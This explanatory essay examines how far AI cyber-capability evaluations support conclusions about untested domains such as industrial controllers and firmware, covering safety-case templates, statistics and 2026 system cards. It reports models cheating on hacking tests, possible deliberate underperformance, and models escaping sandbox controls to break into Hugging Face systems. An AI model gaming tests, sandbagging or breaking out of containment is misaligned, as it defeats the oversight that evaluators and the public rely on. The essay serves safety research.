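# Inferring AI cyber capability in domains that evaluations never tested

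## What it means for a domain to be untested

Companies that build large language models test how well each new model can hack before they release it. A few government bodies do the same, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The results help determine who may use a model and what safeguards it needs. Most of the tests use mainstream software and ordinary office networks. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, gave results for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, 228 open-source projects and the Firefox browser. AISI tests models on a simulated corporate network.

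Suppose a model does well on all of these tests, but none of them involved interfering with the small computer that opens the valves in a waterworks, or with the software built into a router. Saying that the model can probably do those things too goes beyond the results. So does saying that there is no sign it can, at least if the listener takes that to mean somebody looked.

### How evaluators test hacking ability

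The most common test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained puzzle. The evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, in a small computer system, and the model has to find a weakness that lets it read the string. Scoring is easy because the model's answer either matches the flag or doesn't. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists some drawbacks of CTFs. The model is given an explicit goal, while a real attacker faces a much vaguer situation. The model may also have seen published solutions to the puzzle during training.

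A cyber range is a more ambitious test, in which the model must complete many linked steps in a simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from looking around a corporate network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run by any model. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, finished the range in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

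Any such score depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools, a bigger budget and sometimes further training. It also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and keeps it working in a loop. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (word fragments read or written) per attempt on its ranges, and performance was still improving at that limit.

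### How industrial systems and firmware differ

Nearly all of this testing takes place in information technology (IT) settings, meaning ordinary office computers, servers and networks. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), a set of 81 tasks on electrical substation equipment, criticizes existing frameworks for "overwhelmingly" evaluating models in IT settings. It covers operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes. A typical OT device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that takes readings from sensors, runs a stored program and switches or adjusts machinery such as valves and motors accordingly.

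The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) contains the standard comparison of IT and OT. OT networks use many proprietary protocols as well as standard ones, and often unusual operating systems. Control engineers, not IT staff, usually run these networks. Components stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in IT. Proprietary equipment also tends to have little public documentation, which leaves a model less to learn from. Web software tends to return detailed error messages, and Keppler and colleagues point out that IT tests often assume this kind of feedback, which a model can use to correct its mistakes.

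Mistakes also have more serious consequences in industrial systems. Rebooting a server is routine, but many industrial processes run continuously, and operators have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. A model looking for bugs in a copy of a browser can crash it repeatedly without doing harm, but the first crash at a running plant may stop production and prompt an engineer to inspect the equipment.

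Industrial systems also control a physical process. *PLCBench* (2026), a test framework built on real controllers, distinguishes between a controller accepting a command as valid and the command having a real effect on the process, a distinction with no close counterpart in a CTF. An accepted command may achieve nothing of consequence because it concerns something irrelevant to the process, because the controller's own program overwrites it, or because its effect does not last. Getting a lasting effect takes knowledge of the plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* makes this argument from incidents in the second quarter of 2026. An intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed refrigeration compressors, apparently because the intruder understood refrigeration. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a programming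 error, and its developers had never finished the part meant to affect the machinery.

Firmware is the software built into a device such as a router, a camera or a PLC. Outsiders often have it only as compiled machine instructions, without the source code or the programmer's comments. It is also written for particular hardware, so a tester needs the device itself or a convincing imitation of it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, concludes that current agents are strongest when the evidence is ordinary language, source code or familiar command output, and weaker when a task needs specialized representations, as compiled firmware does. Firmware has also had little attention. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed thirteen collections of malicious-code requests and found only one with an explicit firmware category, containing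 roughly 50 prompts. Those collections measure whether a model refuses a request, not whether it could carry the request out, but they give some indication of which domains evaluators have focused on.

Industrial systems and firmware are not necessarily harder for a model. NIST notes that OT increasingly runs on standard computers, operating systems and network protocols, so some IT skill should carry over directly. Older OT equipment often lacks encryption and password protection, which makes parts of an attack easier. Difficulty for people is also a poor guide to difficulty for models. NIST's *New Report* describes how NIST statisticians analysed 22 models' answers to a hard science test and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. An engineer may need years to learn a protocol standard that a model has already learned from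 its training text. Keppler and colleagues saw something similar in models that were strong on the terminology of the substation standard but had trouble keeping track of a live system over many steps.

### Four statements that sound alike

Discussions of AI and infrastructure run together four claims that need quite different evidence.

Saying that a domain was not tested describes the evaluation and implies nothing about the model. Anyone who has the task list can check the statement. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives a clear example of how to word it. Its limitations section lists what the evaluation left out, including malware analysis, network intrusion detection and hardware security, and limits the conclusions to finding and sorting vulnerabilities. Few evaluations are this explicit, so readers often have to work out the gaps from what the results mention.

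The claim that *the model failed the tests it was given* rests on actual testing. To support it, evaluators need to report the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, and preferably to have read the transcripts. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.1, "We have yet to see novel offensive capability", is close to this kind of claim. It reports what testers had observed up to a certain date, and its weight depends on how hard they tried to find such capability.

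The claim that a capability "cannot be ruled out" describes the state of the evidence. It is uninformative on its own because it is true of almost every untested capability. It becomes informative when the speaker explains which result falls short and why. AISI did this for Mythos Preview when it wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the test ranges lacked defenders and defensive tools. A reader can infer that a test on ranges with both would settle the question. Without such an explanation, a reader cannot tell whether the model nearly succeeded or nobody tested it.

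An inability claim holds that a model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards, and it requires the strongest evidence. Sometimes the model's design is enough. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. Design rarely settles the question for hacking, because firmware and industrial traffic can be given to a model as text, just as a web page can. When it doesn't, the claimant has to follow the longer process described in the same paper: map the abilities the harm requires and how they depend on each other, design and run tasks that measure those abilities, and defend the assumptions that link the scores to the harm.

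Researchers disagree about how much that route can establish. *Safety Cases* (2024) allows that an inability argument can be strong if developers demonstrate a large margin of safety, since better scaffolding may add capability after release. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, deny that evaluations can set any upper bound on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have reached a model's best performance. But they accept that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only consider what people can get out of the model, which brings the two positions closer. If evaluators are better at this than any attacker, their failure to elicit a capability is evidence that attackers would fail too. The dispute is then about who the attackers are, since evaluators could plausibly outdo an amateur but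 are much less likely to outdo a well-funded state. In an untested domain, that question does not yet arise, because nobody has measured a margin of safety.

### What ten failures show

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and fails every time. Let *p* be its true chance of success on one attempt, and assume the attempts are independent. The chance of ten failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^10. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

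(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten straight failures are therefore consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a model that succeeds one time in four. More attempts tighten this upper bound on the success rate, but slowly.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The formula applies to any count of yes-or-no trials. *Optimal finite-copy readout of three-qubit entanglement with state retention* (2026) uses it for quantum measurements and likewise cautions that a finite run of zeros limits a quantity without showing that it is exactly zero. The ordinary textbook error bar works badly here because it estimates uncertainty from the spread of the results. Ten identical failures have no spread, so it gives a success rate of zero with no uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper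 on error bars in language-model testing, recommends other intervals for small samples, including the Wilson interval, which still has some width when every trial fails.

A low success rate can still matter to an attacker, who may try more often than the evaluator did. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 5% fails all ten of an evaluator's attempts about 60% of the time. An attacker who uses the same model fifty times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

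The bound also applies only to the puzzle tested. Ten attempts at one puzzle provide little evidence about the success rate on another, even in the same field. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The bound also assumes that the model runs the same way each time, with the same scaffold and token budget. Raising the budget may change *p*.

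If a domain supplied no tasks, the chance of seeing no successes in it is (1 − *p*)^0, which equals 1 whatever *p* is. The data therefore rule out no value of *p*, and the upper bound is 100%. A thousand failures on web applications would not change that bound for PLCs. They might be a reason to expect the model to do poorly on a PLC, but that inference would depend on an argument about how the two kinds of work resemble each other.

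### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A single genuine success shows that a capability exists. After Mythos Preview took over the simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, AISI wrote that the model was "at least capable" of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended company systems where it already had network access. That wording is right because the results show the ability but leave the success rate very uncertain (a standard 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%).

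The success must be genuine. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI checked transcripts of its hacking tests for prohibited shortcuts, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the evaluation software. Every model in the analysis attempted some. A model that finds the flag this way has shown a different skill from the one the evaluator meant to measure. NIST treats this as a threat to external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test, and goes by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a written rule. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, which is laborious but can usually settle whether a given success was genuine.

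Failures are harder to interpret because the model may lack the skill or the elicitation may have been weak. In the best-known example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Barnett and Thiergart recount that after another team gave it a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% on repeated attempts. Other changes have produced smaller gains. When Anthropic had the test software urge Mythos 5.1 to keep going each time it stopped early, the model's average on one exploit benchmark rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. Keppler and colleagues saw a larger effect from tools made for substation protocols, which raised success from 58.1% to 77.8%. Evaluators cannot tell in advance whether better elicitation would produce a small gain or a large one.

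A model can also fail a task before it reaches the part that tests the ability of interest. Mythos Preview failed AISI's industrial range after getting stuck in its IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its OT skill. Sometimes the test itself is broken, as when AISI found that it had misconfigured one of its hacking tasks so that no model could have solved it. Scores alone don't distinguish such a failure from any other. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might recognize a test and underperform on purpose.

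Some invented numbers illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose a model with the skill would still fail a given test 40% of the time, for one of these other reasons, and a model without it would appear to pass 1% of the time, through a shortcut nobody caught. If the model is initially as likely to have the skill as not, a pass raises the probability that it has the skill to about 98%, while a failure raises the probability that it lacks the skill to only about 71%. Evaluators can raise the second figure by reading transcripts, fixing broken tasks, supplying better tools and letting the model start from beyond the obstacle, because each of these makes a capable model less likely to fail.

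If no evaluation has tested a model on PLCs or routers, there is no pass or failure to use as evidence of its skill with them. Any claim about that skill has to rely on transfer, the carrying over of skill from tested tasks to different ones, often with a proxy task standing in for the ability that nobody can test directly. Barnett and Thiergart show that a test score supports statistical predictions only about questions from the same set. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard security test, one can predict a similar score on other questions from that set. They warn that the model may do considerably better than its score suggests on real tasks, which do not come from that set.

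## A safety case that argues from hacking puzzles to critical infrastructure

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the developer of a hypothetical model would have to show before concluding that its release posed no unacceptable cyber risk. Researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI published the paper in November 2024, and it is still the fullest public example of an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The paper's worked example starts with attacks on critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water supply, and ends with scores on hacking puzzles, so readers can see which assumptions connect the two.

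A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. Many other industries have since adopted it. In March 2024, *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, sorted the arguments an AI developer might make into four kinds. An inability argument holds that the system is not capable of doing the harmful thing. A control argument holds that the system could not do it given the safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system would reliably behave well even though it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers developers have reason to trust. Developers would start with inability arguments and need the other kinds as models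 improved.

Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument because they considered it the simplest and best understood, and because developers already relied on it. A company that cites low test scores as a reason not to worry is making an inability argument, even if it never writes one down. Marie Buhl, one of the template's authors, had sketched a shorter case with other colleagues a month earlier in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They listed capability red lines and the evidence that a model had not crossed them, but did not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

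### The parts of the argument

The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Claims are statements about the world, vague at the top of the case ("no unacceptable risk") and specific at the bottom (a model's score on a particular test). Evidence, such as test results or an outside reviewer's report, supports the specific claims. Arguments connect one level to the next.

Most of these steps either split a claim into parts or replace it with a similar claim that is easier to check. Each step relies on an assumption, called a side-claim. Splitting a claim assumes that the parts cover the whole, and replacing it assumes that the two claims are similar enough.

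A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might fail despite the evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which uses this template as its test case, distinguishes three types. Take the claim that a model cannot help anyone attack a PLC, with poor CTF scores as the evidence. A report that the model had helped someone attack a PLC would *rebut* the claim. Finding that evaluators had misconfigured the puzzles would *undermine* the evidence. The objection that web puzzles reveal little about industrial controllers would *undercut* the inference from the scores to the claim, even if the scores are accurate. Doubts about untested domains are mostly undercutting, so evaluators cannot remove them by checking the existing results more carefully.

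### From national infrastructure to a puzzle score

The case begins with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they thought one would suggest more rigor than evaluators could deliver. They then split cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use well-understood techniques, and novel attacks, which do not resemble known ones.

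For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues work through one in full, in which a "technical non-expert" finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. This attacker is someone like a data analyst, with technical skills but little or no security knowledge, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spare. The next tier up is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience and the same budget. The AI model provides uplift if it makes the analyst as effective as the apprentice, so the developer has to show that it does not.

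The developer cannot test volunteers on a working power grid, so it uses proxy tasks, in this case two suites of CTFs, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The discovery tasks range from locating a known flaw from a short description to finding complex flaws that existing tools miss, and some could come from Cybench, a public collection of CTFs. The definition of the exploitation suite mentions web and operating-system attacks, but neither suite's definition mentions industrial protocols or controllers. To set the pass mark, evaluators would ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same CTFs with only internet search for help.

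The developer then runs the tests. In automated runs, software grades a model that works alone or with occasional hints from a person. People attempt the tasks with the model's help in uplift experiments. Goemans and colleagues want automated runs as well as uplift experiments because an attacker with some skill could build an agent that achieves more than they would by typing questions into a chat window. The developer must also show that the testers made no material errors and tried as hard to bring out the model's ability as the attacker in the risk model would.

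If the model does badly enough, the safety case starts from a claim such as "the model did not score above the apprentice baseline". Barrett and colleagues note that this claim follows directly from the recorded result, so an assessor can give it a probability of 1. The uncertainty is in the steps from that claim to a conclusion about the power grid.

### What the puzzles would have to predict

The step from infrastructure to CTFs depends on the claim that a model that fails the puzzles cannot help with the real attack. This is a stronger claim than that good hackers do well on the puzzles. Goemans and colleagues offer two ways to defend it. The puzzles may involve much the same steps as the attack, or they may predict success at it for some other reason.

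CTF challenges plausibly resemble attacks on some critical infrastructure. The paper's definition of critical national infrastructure includes health and telecommunications, and hospitals and phone companies run many ordinary web servers. A CTF about a web server has much more in common with attacking one of those servers than with making a PLC do lasting damage, which also takes knowledge of the physical process. The side-claim may be reasonable for a water company's billing office but doubtful for its pumps, and a safety case that treats "infrastructure" as a single target hides this difference.

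Evaluators can learn whether CTF scores predict success on PLCs only by testing models on both, and PLCs would then no longer be an untested domain. They could do this with older models and assume that the relationship holds for newer ones. Goemans and colleagues also suggest expert judgment and "prediction evals", which check how well people can forecast a model's results under untested conditions. Both are probably cheaper than building an industrial range, but an expert's estimate is hard to check in a domain where nobody has observed a model's performance.

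The pass mark has the same problem. An apprentice who has spent two years on an office security team may know no more about substation protocols than the data analyst, so "apprentice level" on the puzzles need not correspond to any particular level of danger at a plant. Goemans and colleagues also worry that volunteers in the experiments that would set the pass mark may not share the motives and practical constraints of real attackers.

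Running more CTFs helps less than one might expect. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, *E2*, adds to confidence in a claim *C* once a first piece, *E1*, is in hand:

P(*C* | *E1* and *E2*) / P(*C* | *E1*) = P(*E2* | *C* and *E1*) / P(*E2* | *E1*)

The right-hand side is large when *E2* would be surprising given *E1* alone but unsurprising if *C* is also true. As an example with invented figures, let *C* be the claim that a model cannot attack PLCs, and suppose an evaluator is 75% confident in *C* after the model fails one CTF suite. The example assumes that a model without the skill always fails. If the model does have the skill, it will probably still fail a second, similar suite, say with a 90% chance, for the same reason that it failed the first. A second failure therefore raises the evaluator's confidence only to 77%. Failing an industrial test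 that a skilled model would fail just 20% of the time would raise it to 94%. This is why a different kind of test is more informative than another of the same kind.

Commercial pressure may also lead evaluators to pick tasks on which the model performs poorly, which Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater. They suggest having outsiders validate the selection. Even without such pressure, a domain can go untested because CTFs are easier to build and score than industrial tests.

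### Attacks that nobody listed

A domain can drop out of the case even earlier, when the developer lists the risk models. The side-claim here is that the list contains every risk model that matters. If nobody thinks of router firmware, no later step will add it, because every later test is for an attack on the list. Goemans and colleagues suggest relying on risk modeling by authoritative third parties and having outsiders check the developer's choices. They also record the defeater that governments keep some attack methods secret for national security reasons. This is presumably a bigger problem for power grids than for online shops.

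Novel attacks have their own branch because developers cannot write tests for attacks that nobody has imagined. The claim is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. The evidence is that the developer will watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters. Harm may occur before monitoring can catch it, particularly with open-source models, which the developer cannot recall. Developers also have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

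A developer's promise to notice trouble and switch the model off is a safeguard, so it is out of place in an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards. At best, the branch shows that a model's help with novel attacks would not last long. Feakins and colleagues object to the same branch on formal grounds, because the notation calls for an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim, and this branch attaches the evidence directly to the claim.

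Barrett and colleagues filled in the missing steps with hypothetical details. They suppose that the developer detects any novel attack within one day and needs at most seven days in total to detect it and take the model offline. They also suppose that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of losses in the seven days after its detection. The conclusion is that an attack using AI will not exceed that amount either. This changes the claim from "no risk" to "no more than $1 billion of damage", and it depends on AI-enabled attacks being no faster or more destructive than earlier ones. Barrett and colleagues do not present the argument as strong. They note that attackers sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices, and that the argument counts only monetary harm. Leaving out other harms is a serious omission for infrastructure, since the main harm to a town without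 clean water is not financial.

Attacks in an untested domain may not belong in the branch for novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues treat every attack as either conventional or novel. Their glossary defines a conventional attack as one that uses well-understood techniques already in use, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. A familiar technique against an obscure controller is conventional by this definition. It needs its own risk model and test, and a developer who watches only for novel attacks could miss it. An unknown method that requires no speculative AI capability fits neither definition.

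### If a model fails the easy tasks

No developer can test every combination of attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those in which the least sophisticated capabilities could still cause harm. They reason that if a model cannot manage these, another area of high concern is unlikely. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a summary of the paper, says that a system that cannot take the easiest risky actions is "very likely to be incapable of more difficult actions".

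This premise would let a developer draw conclusions about PLCs without connecting a model to one, provided that attacking a PLC is harder than the tasks the model failed.

The reasoning is sound for a weak enough model. If a model cannot write a working ten-line program, evaluators don't need to test it on a substation to conclude that it will not take one over, because nearly every attack involves writing short programs or something equally basic.

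The argument is weaker when the failed task is merely easier than the attack and not a component of it. The developer then has to assume that any model that can do a harder task can also do the easier ones. This is roughly true of people, because they tend to learn things in a similar order. An engineer who can attack a PLC has probably learned some basic networking first. There is less reason to expect the same order in language models, which learn from whatever text their developers collected. NIST's finding about difficulty labels concerned science questions, so it isn't conclusive for hacking, but it is a reason not to assume that models follow the human order. The unevenness that Keppler and colleagues saw in models working on substation equipment is another.

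The easiest harmful action might be in the domain that nobody tested. Goemans and colleagues rank targets from soft ones to "hardened" infrastructure with regular audits and up-to-date defenses. Plenty of industrial equipment lacks these protections, such as older devices without passwords. A developer who looks for the easiest risk models only among office systems would miss those that involve this equipment.

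How much help an attacker needs from a model also depends on the attacker's skill. A novice, such as a data analyst who wants to attack a plant, needs help at almost every stage, so a model that is bad at any one of them may not provide enough. A disgruntled control engineer or a state's hacking team may need help with only one stage, such as making sense of a compiled program. A model could therefore fail a test based on the novice and still be valuable to the expert. The scheme Goemans and colleagues use includes experts and states, but testing the easiest risk models first gives a developer a reason to stop before testing for those attackers.

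Once a model passes the easy tasks, the premise "if it cannot do A, it cannot do B" no longer supports any conclusion about B. Passing does not show that the model can attack a PLC, but it removes the developer's reason for thinking that it cannot. The developer can then either test the model on PLCs or find a harder task that the model still fails and that any attack on a PLC would require. Such tasks still existed in November 2024. Since Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate range, it has been difficult to think of an office-network task that would qualify.

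The AI Security Institute had foreseen the general problem. It wrote that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds, because it then matters more whether the tests capture the risky ability and whether the thresholds are in the right place. It thought developers of more capable systems would have to argue from safeguards, although those arguments would usually still include some claims about inability.

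### How doubts add up

Goemans and colleagues acknowledged the template's weaknesses. It treats each claim as certain once it has support, whereas a developer would have more confidence in some claims than in others. Three of the side-claims about completeness have no evidence behind them: that conventional and novel attacks together cover every possibility, that a proxy task is adequate if the choice of tasks and the pass mark are adequate, and that weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only important ways to underestimate its capabilities. Reliable data from uplift experiments is scarce. The template also measures uplift purely as skill, so it would miss a model that let an attacker launch a hundred times as many attacks of the same quality. The paper left AI systems that attack on their own for later research because such capabilities were "speculative",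 which was a fair description in 2024 but no longer is.

Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the all-or-nothing claims with probabilities. Suppose a conclusion requires all of *n* components to be true, and an assessor has confidence *p* in each. If the components are independent, confidence in the conclusion is *p*^*n*. Even if they are not, it is at least 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), which is 1 minus the sum of the doubts about each component. Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a seven-component fragment of the template and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every component.

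| Confidence in each of seven components | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding up doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

The whole template has many more than seven components. One weak component also limits how much confidence the argument can justify. If an assessor is 60% confident that CTF scores predict performance on PLCs, and the conclusion depends on it, the argument cannot justify more than 60% confidence. More attempts and independent reviews strengthen other components but don't raise that limit. A separate argument for the same conclusion could raise it, as Barrett and colleagues mention. For PLCs, the obvious basis for a separate argument is a direct test.

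Finding credible numbers for the components is harder than combining them. As an experiment, Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts such as economists and policy analysts and estimate how likely each of the template's defeaters was to hold. The panel gave a 68% chance that aggregated scores miss real capabilities and a 66% chance that evaluators under pressure would bias the choice of tasks. Repeated runs varied by only a few percentage points, but consistent estimates could still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues had checked the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where it was better calibrated than the site's own forecasters. This check also uses a test in one domain to infer ability in another, and it is weak evidence that the panel can judge CTFs.

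In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, recommend it only for comparisons, such as deciding which doubt to address first.

### Criticism and replies

The most thorough published criticism comes from Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, who argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries without much of the practice that made it useful there. In those industries, a safety case develops with the system from early design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. AI developers mostly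 make their safety cases at the end, arguing that a finished model is safe because testing has found nothing wrong with it.

Inability cases are especially exposed to this objection because they rest mostly on negative test results, and an untested domain has none. Evidence from earlier in development might help a little. Feakins and colleagues do not work through a cyber case, but a developer could, for example, record how much firmware and industrial documentation went into the training data. Better records would still not show whether skill at CTFs carries over to PLCs.

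Goemans and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. They wrote that a comprehensive case covering all risks over a frontier model's whole life did not seem feasible, and they offered templates as building blocks for one.

Some AI researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt, whose objections Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Barrett and colleagues give this worry some support. They describe a safety case as motivated reasoning, because a developer sets out to show that its own product is safe, and they propose bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt's complaint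 applies to "paper safety", the engineers' term for documents that rubber-stamp a decision.

Feakins and colleagues also answer Bowen and colleagues, who complain that a developer needs only one compelling case, about the model either with or without its safeguards, and can then stop testing. They think this complaint misreads the British military standards that Bowen and colleagues rely on, since the armed forces keep reassessing equipment until they retire it. Feakins and colleagues are probably right about military practice, but the complaint still partly applies to inability cases, because a developer who has shown that a model is harmless without safeguards has little reason to test the safeguards.

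### What laboratories have done since

In its summary, the AI Security Institute asked organizations to apply templates like this one to real systems, but no laboratory appears to have published a full inability case for cyber. Barrett and colleagues had to invent the details of their case in 2025, and in March 2026 Feakins and colleagues still described the existing AI safety cases as theoretical "sketches". Companies do publish test results with their models, but readers generally have to supply the side-claims and defeaters themselves.

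In 2026, OpenAI began using the term "safety case" for a different kind of argument. Under its earlier policy, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company wrote one report on whether a model had crossed a risk threshold and another on its safeguards, and an internal group reviewed both. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

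OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, described four layers of protection: training models to behave as intended, isolating them in restricted environments called sandboxes, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, and gives more weight to the model's own good behavior after release.

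In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, a case built on these protections would make control and trustworthiness arguments. OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument about cyber for its strongest models, because its *Path to Astra* had announced on September 1 that one of them met the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability. A control argument can still include narrower inability claims, such as the claim that a model cannot get out of a particular sandbox, but those can fail as well. 日本時事新聞 reports that during an internal cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now tests the sandbox claim directly by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research sandboxes.

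## What Anthropic's 2026 system cards tested in cybersecurity

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model. The card is a long report on how the model was tested, what the results were, and what the company concluded about risk. None of the cards is a safety case, but a reader can use them to check how far the conclusions go beyond the tests.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only in April 2026. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, followed in June. Anthropic could offer Fable to the public because it blocks most hacking requests. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic considers less capable overall, came out in July. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 came out in September, and the 5.2 versions in November.

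### What the tests target

Finding a vulnerability means locating a flaw in a program, and exploiting it means turning that flaw into something an attacker can use, such as a way to run their own code on the machine. Anthropic's tests measure these two skills in different proportions.

ExploitBench tests only exploitation, using 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw itself. Automatic checks then award up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Anthropic tested each model on every flaw five times in each of two modes, for 410 runs per model.

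OSS-Fuzz, an internal test named after the Google bug-hunting project that its targets come from, covers both skills. The model receives a fully patched open-source program and a starting point, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for crashing the program through a memory error and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. The tests reported in the June, July and September cards used about 830 starting points in 228 projects.

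In the Firefox 147 test, Anthropic gives the model 50 categories of crashes that an older model had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model has to turn one of these crashes into an exploit that copies a secret file. Anthropic runs the engine without the browser's sandbox and several other defenses, so a successful exploit is not a working attack on Firefox.

ExploitGym, built by academic researchers with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also starts from known flaws. The version in the cards has 869 flaws, of which 502 are in ordinary open-source programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic called this a "broad target set" in a post about exploit benchmarks. The set is broader than a single browser engine, but its three domains don't include routers or controllers. *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark,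 describes the flaws as coming from "popular software projects".

The remaining tests use simulated networks. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, has models plan and carry out long operations based on real incidents. Its networks include monitoring that responds to intruders and simulated employees with varying security awareness. AISI contributed results from three cyber ranges: "The Last Ones", a corporate network; "Doing Life", a similar network with antivirus software and other basic defenses; and "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system.

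Anthropic changed this suite as models improved. It dropped Cybench, the CTF collection, because Mythos Preview had solved every challenge. In July it dropped CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, and added CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. Replacing saturated tests was sensible, since Epoch AI, a research group, found that near-maximum scores on early benchmarks had hidden a large gap between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The updated suite separates strong models better but covers few new kinds of target, because the newer tests, apart from CyScenarioBench, require harder work on the same sort of software.

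### Covered, partly covered and absent

The table sorts the capability tests in three of the cards by target. "Partly" means that a test involved the domain but didn't support a firm conclusion about it.

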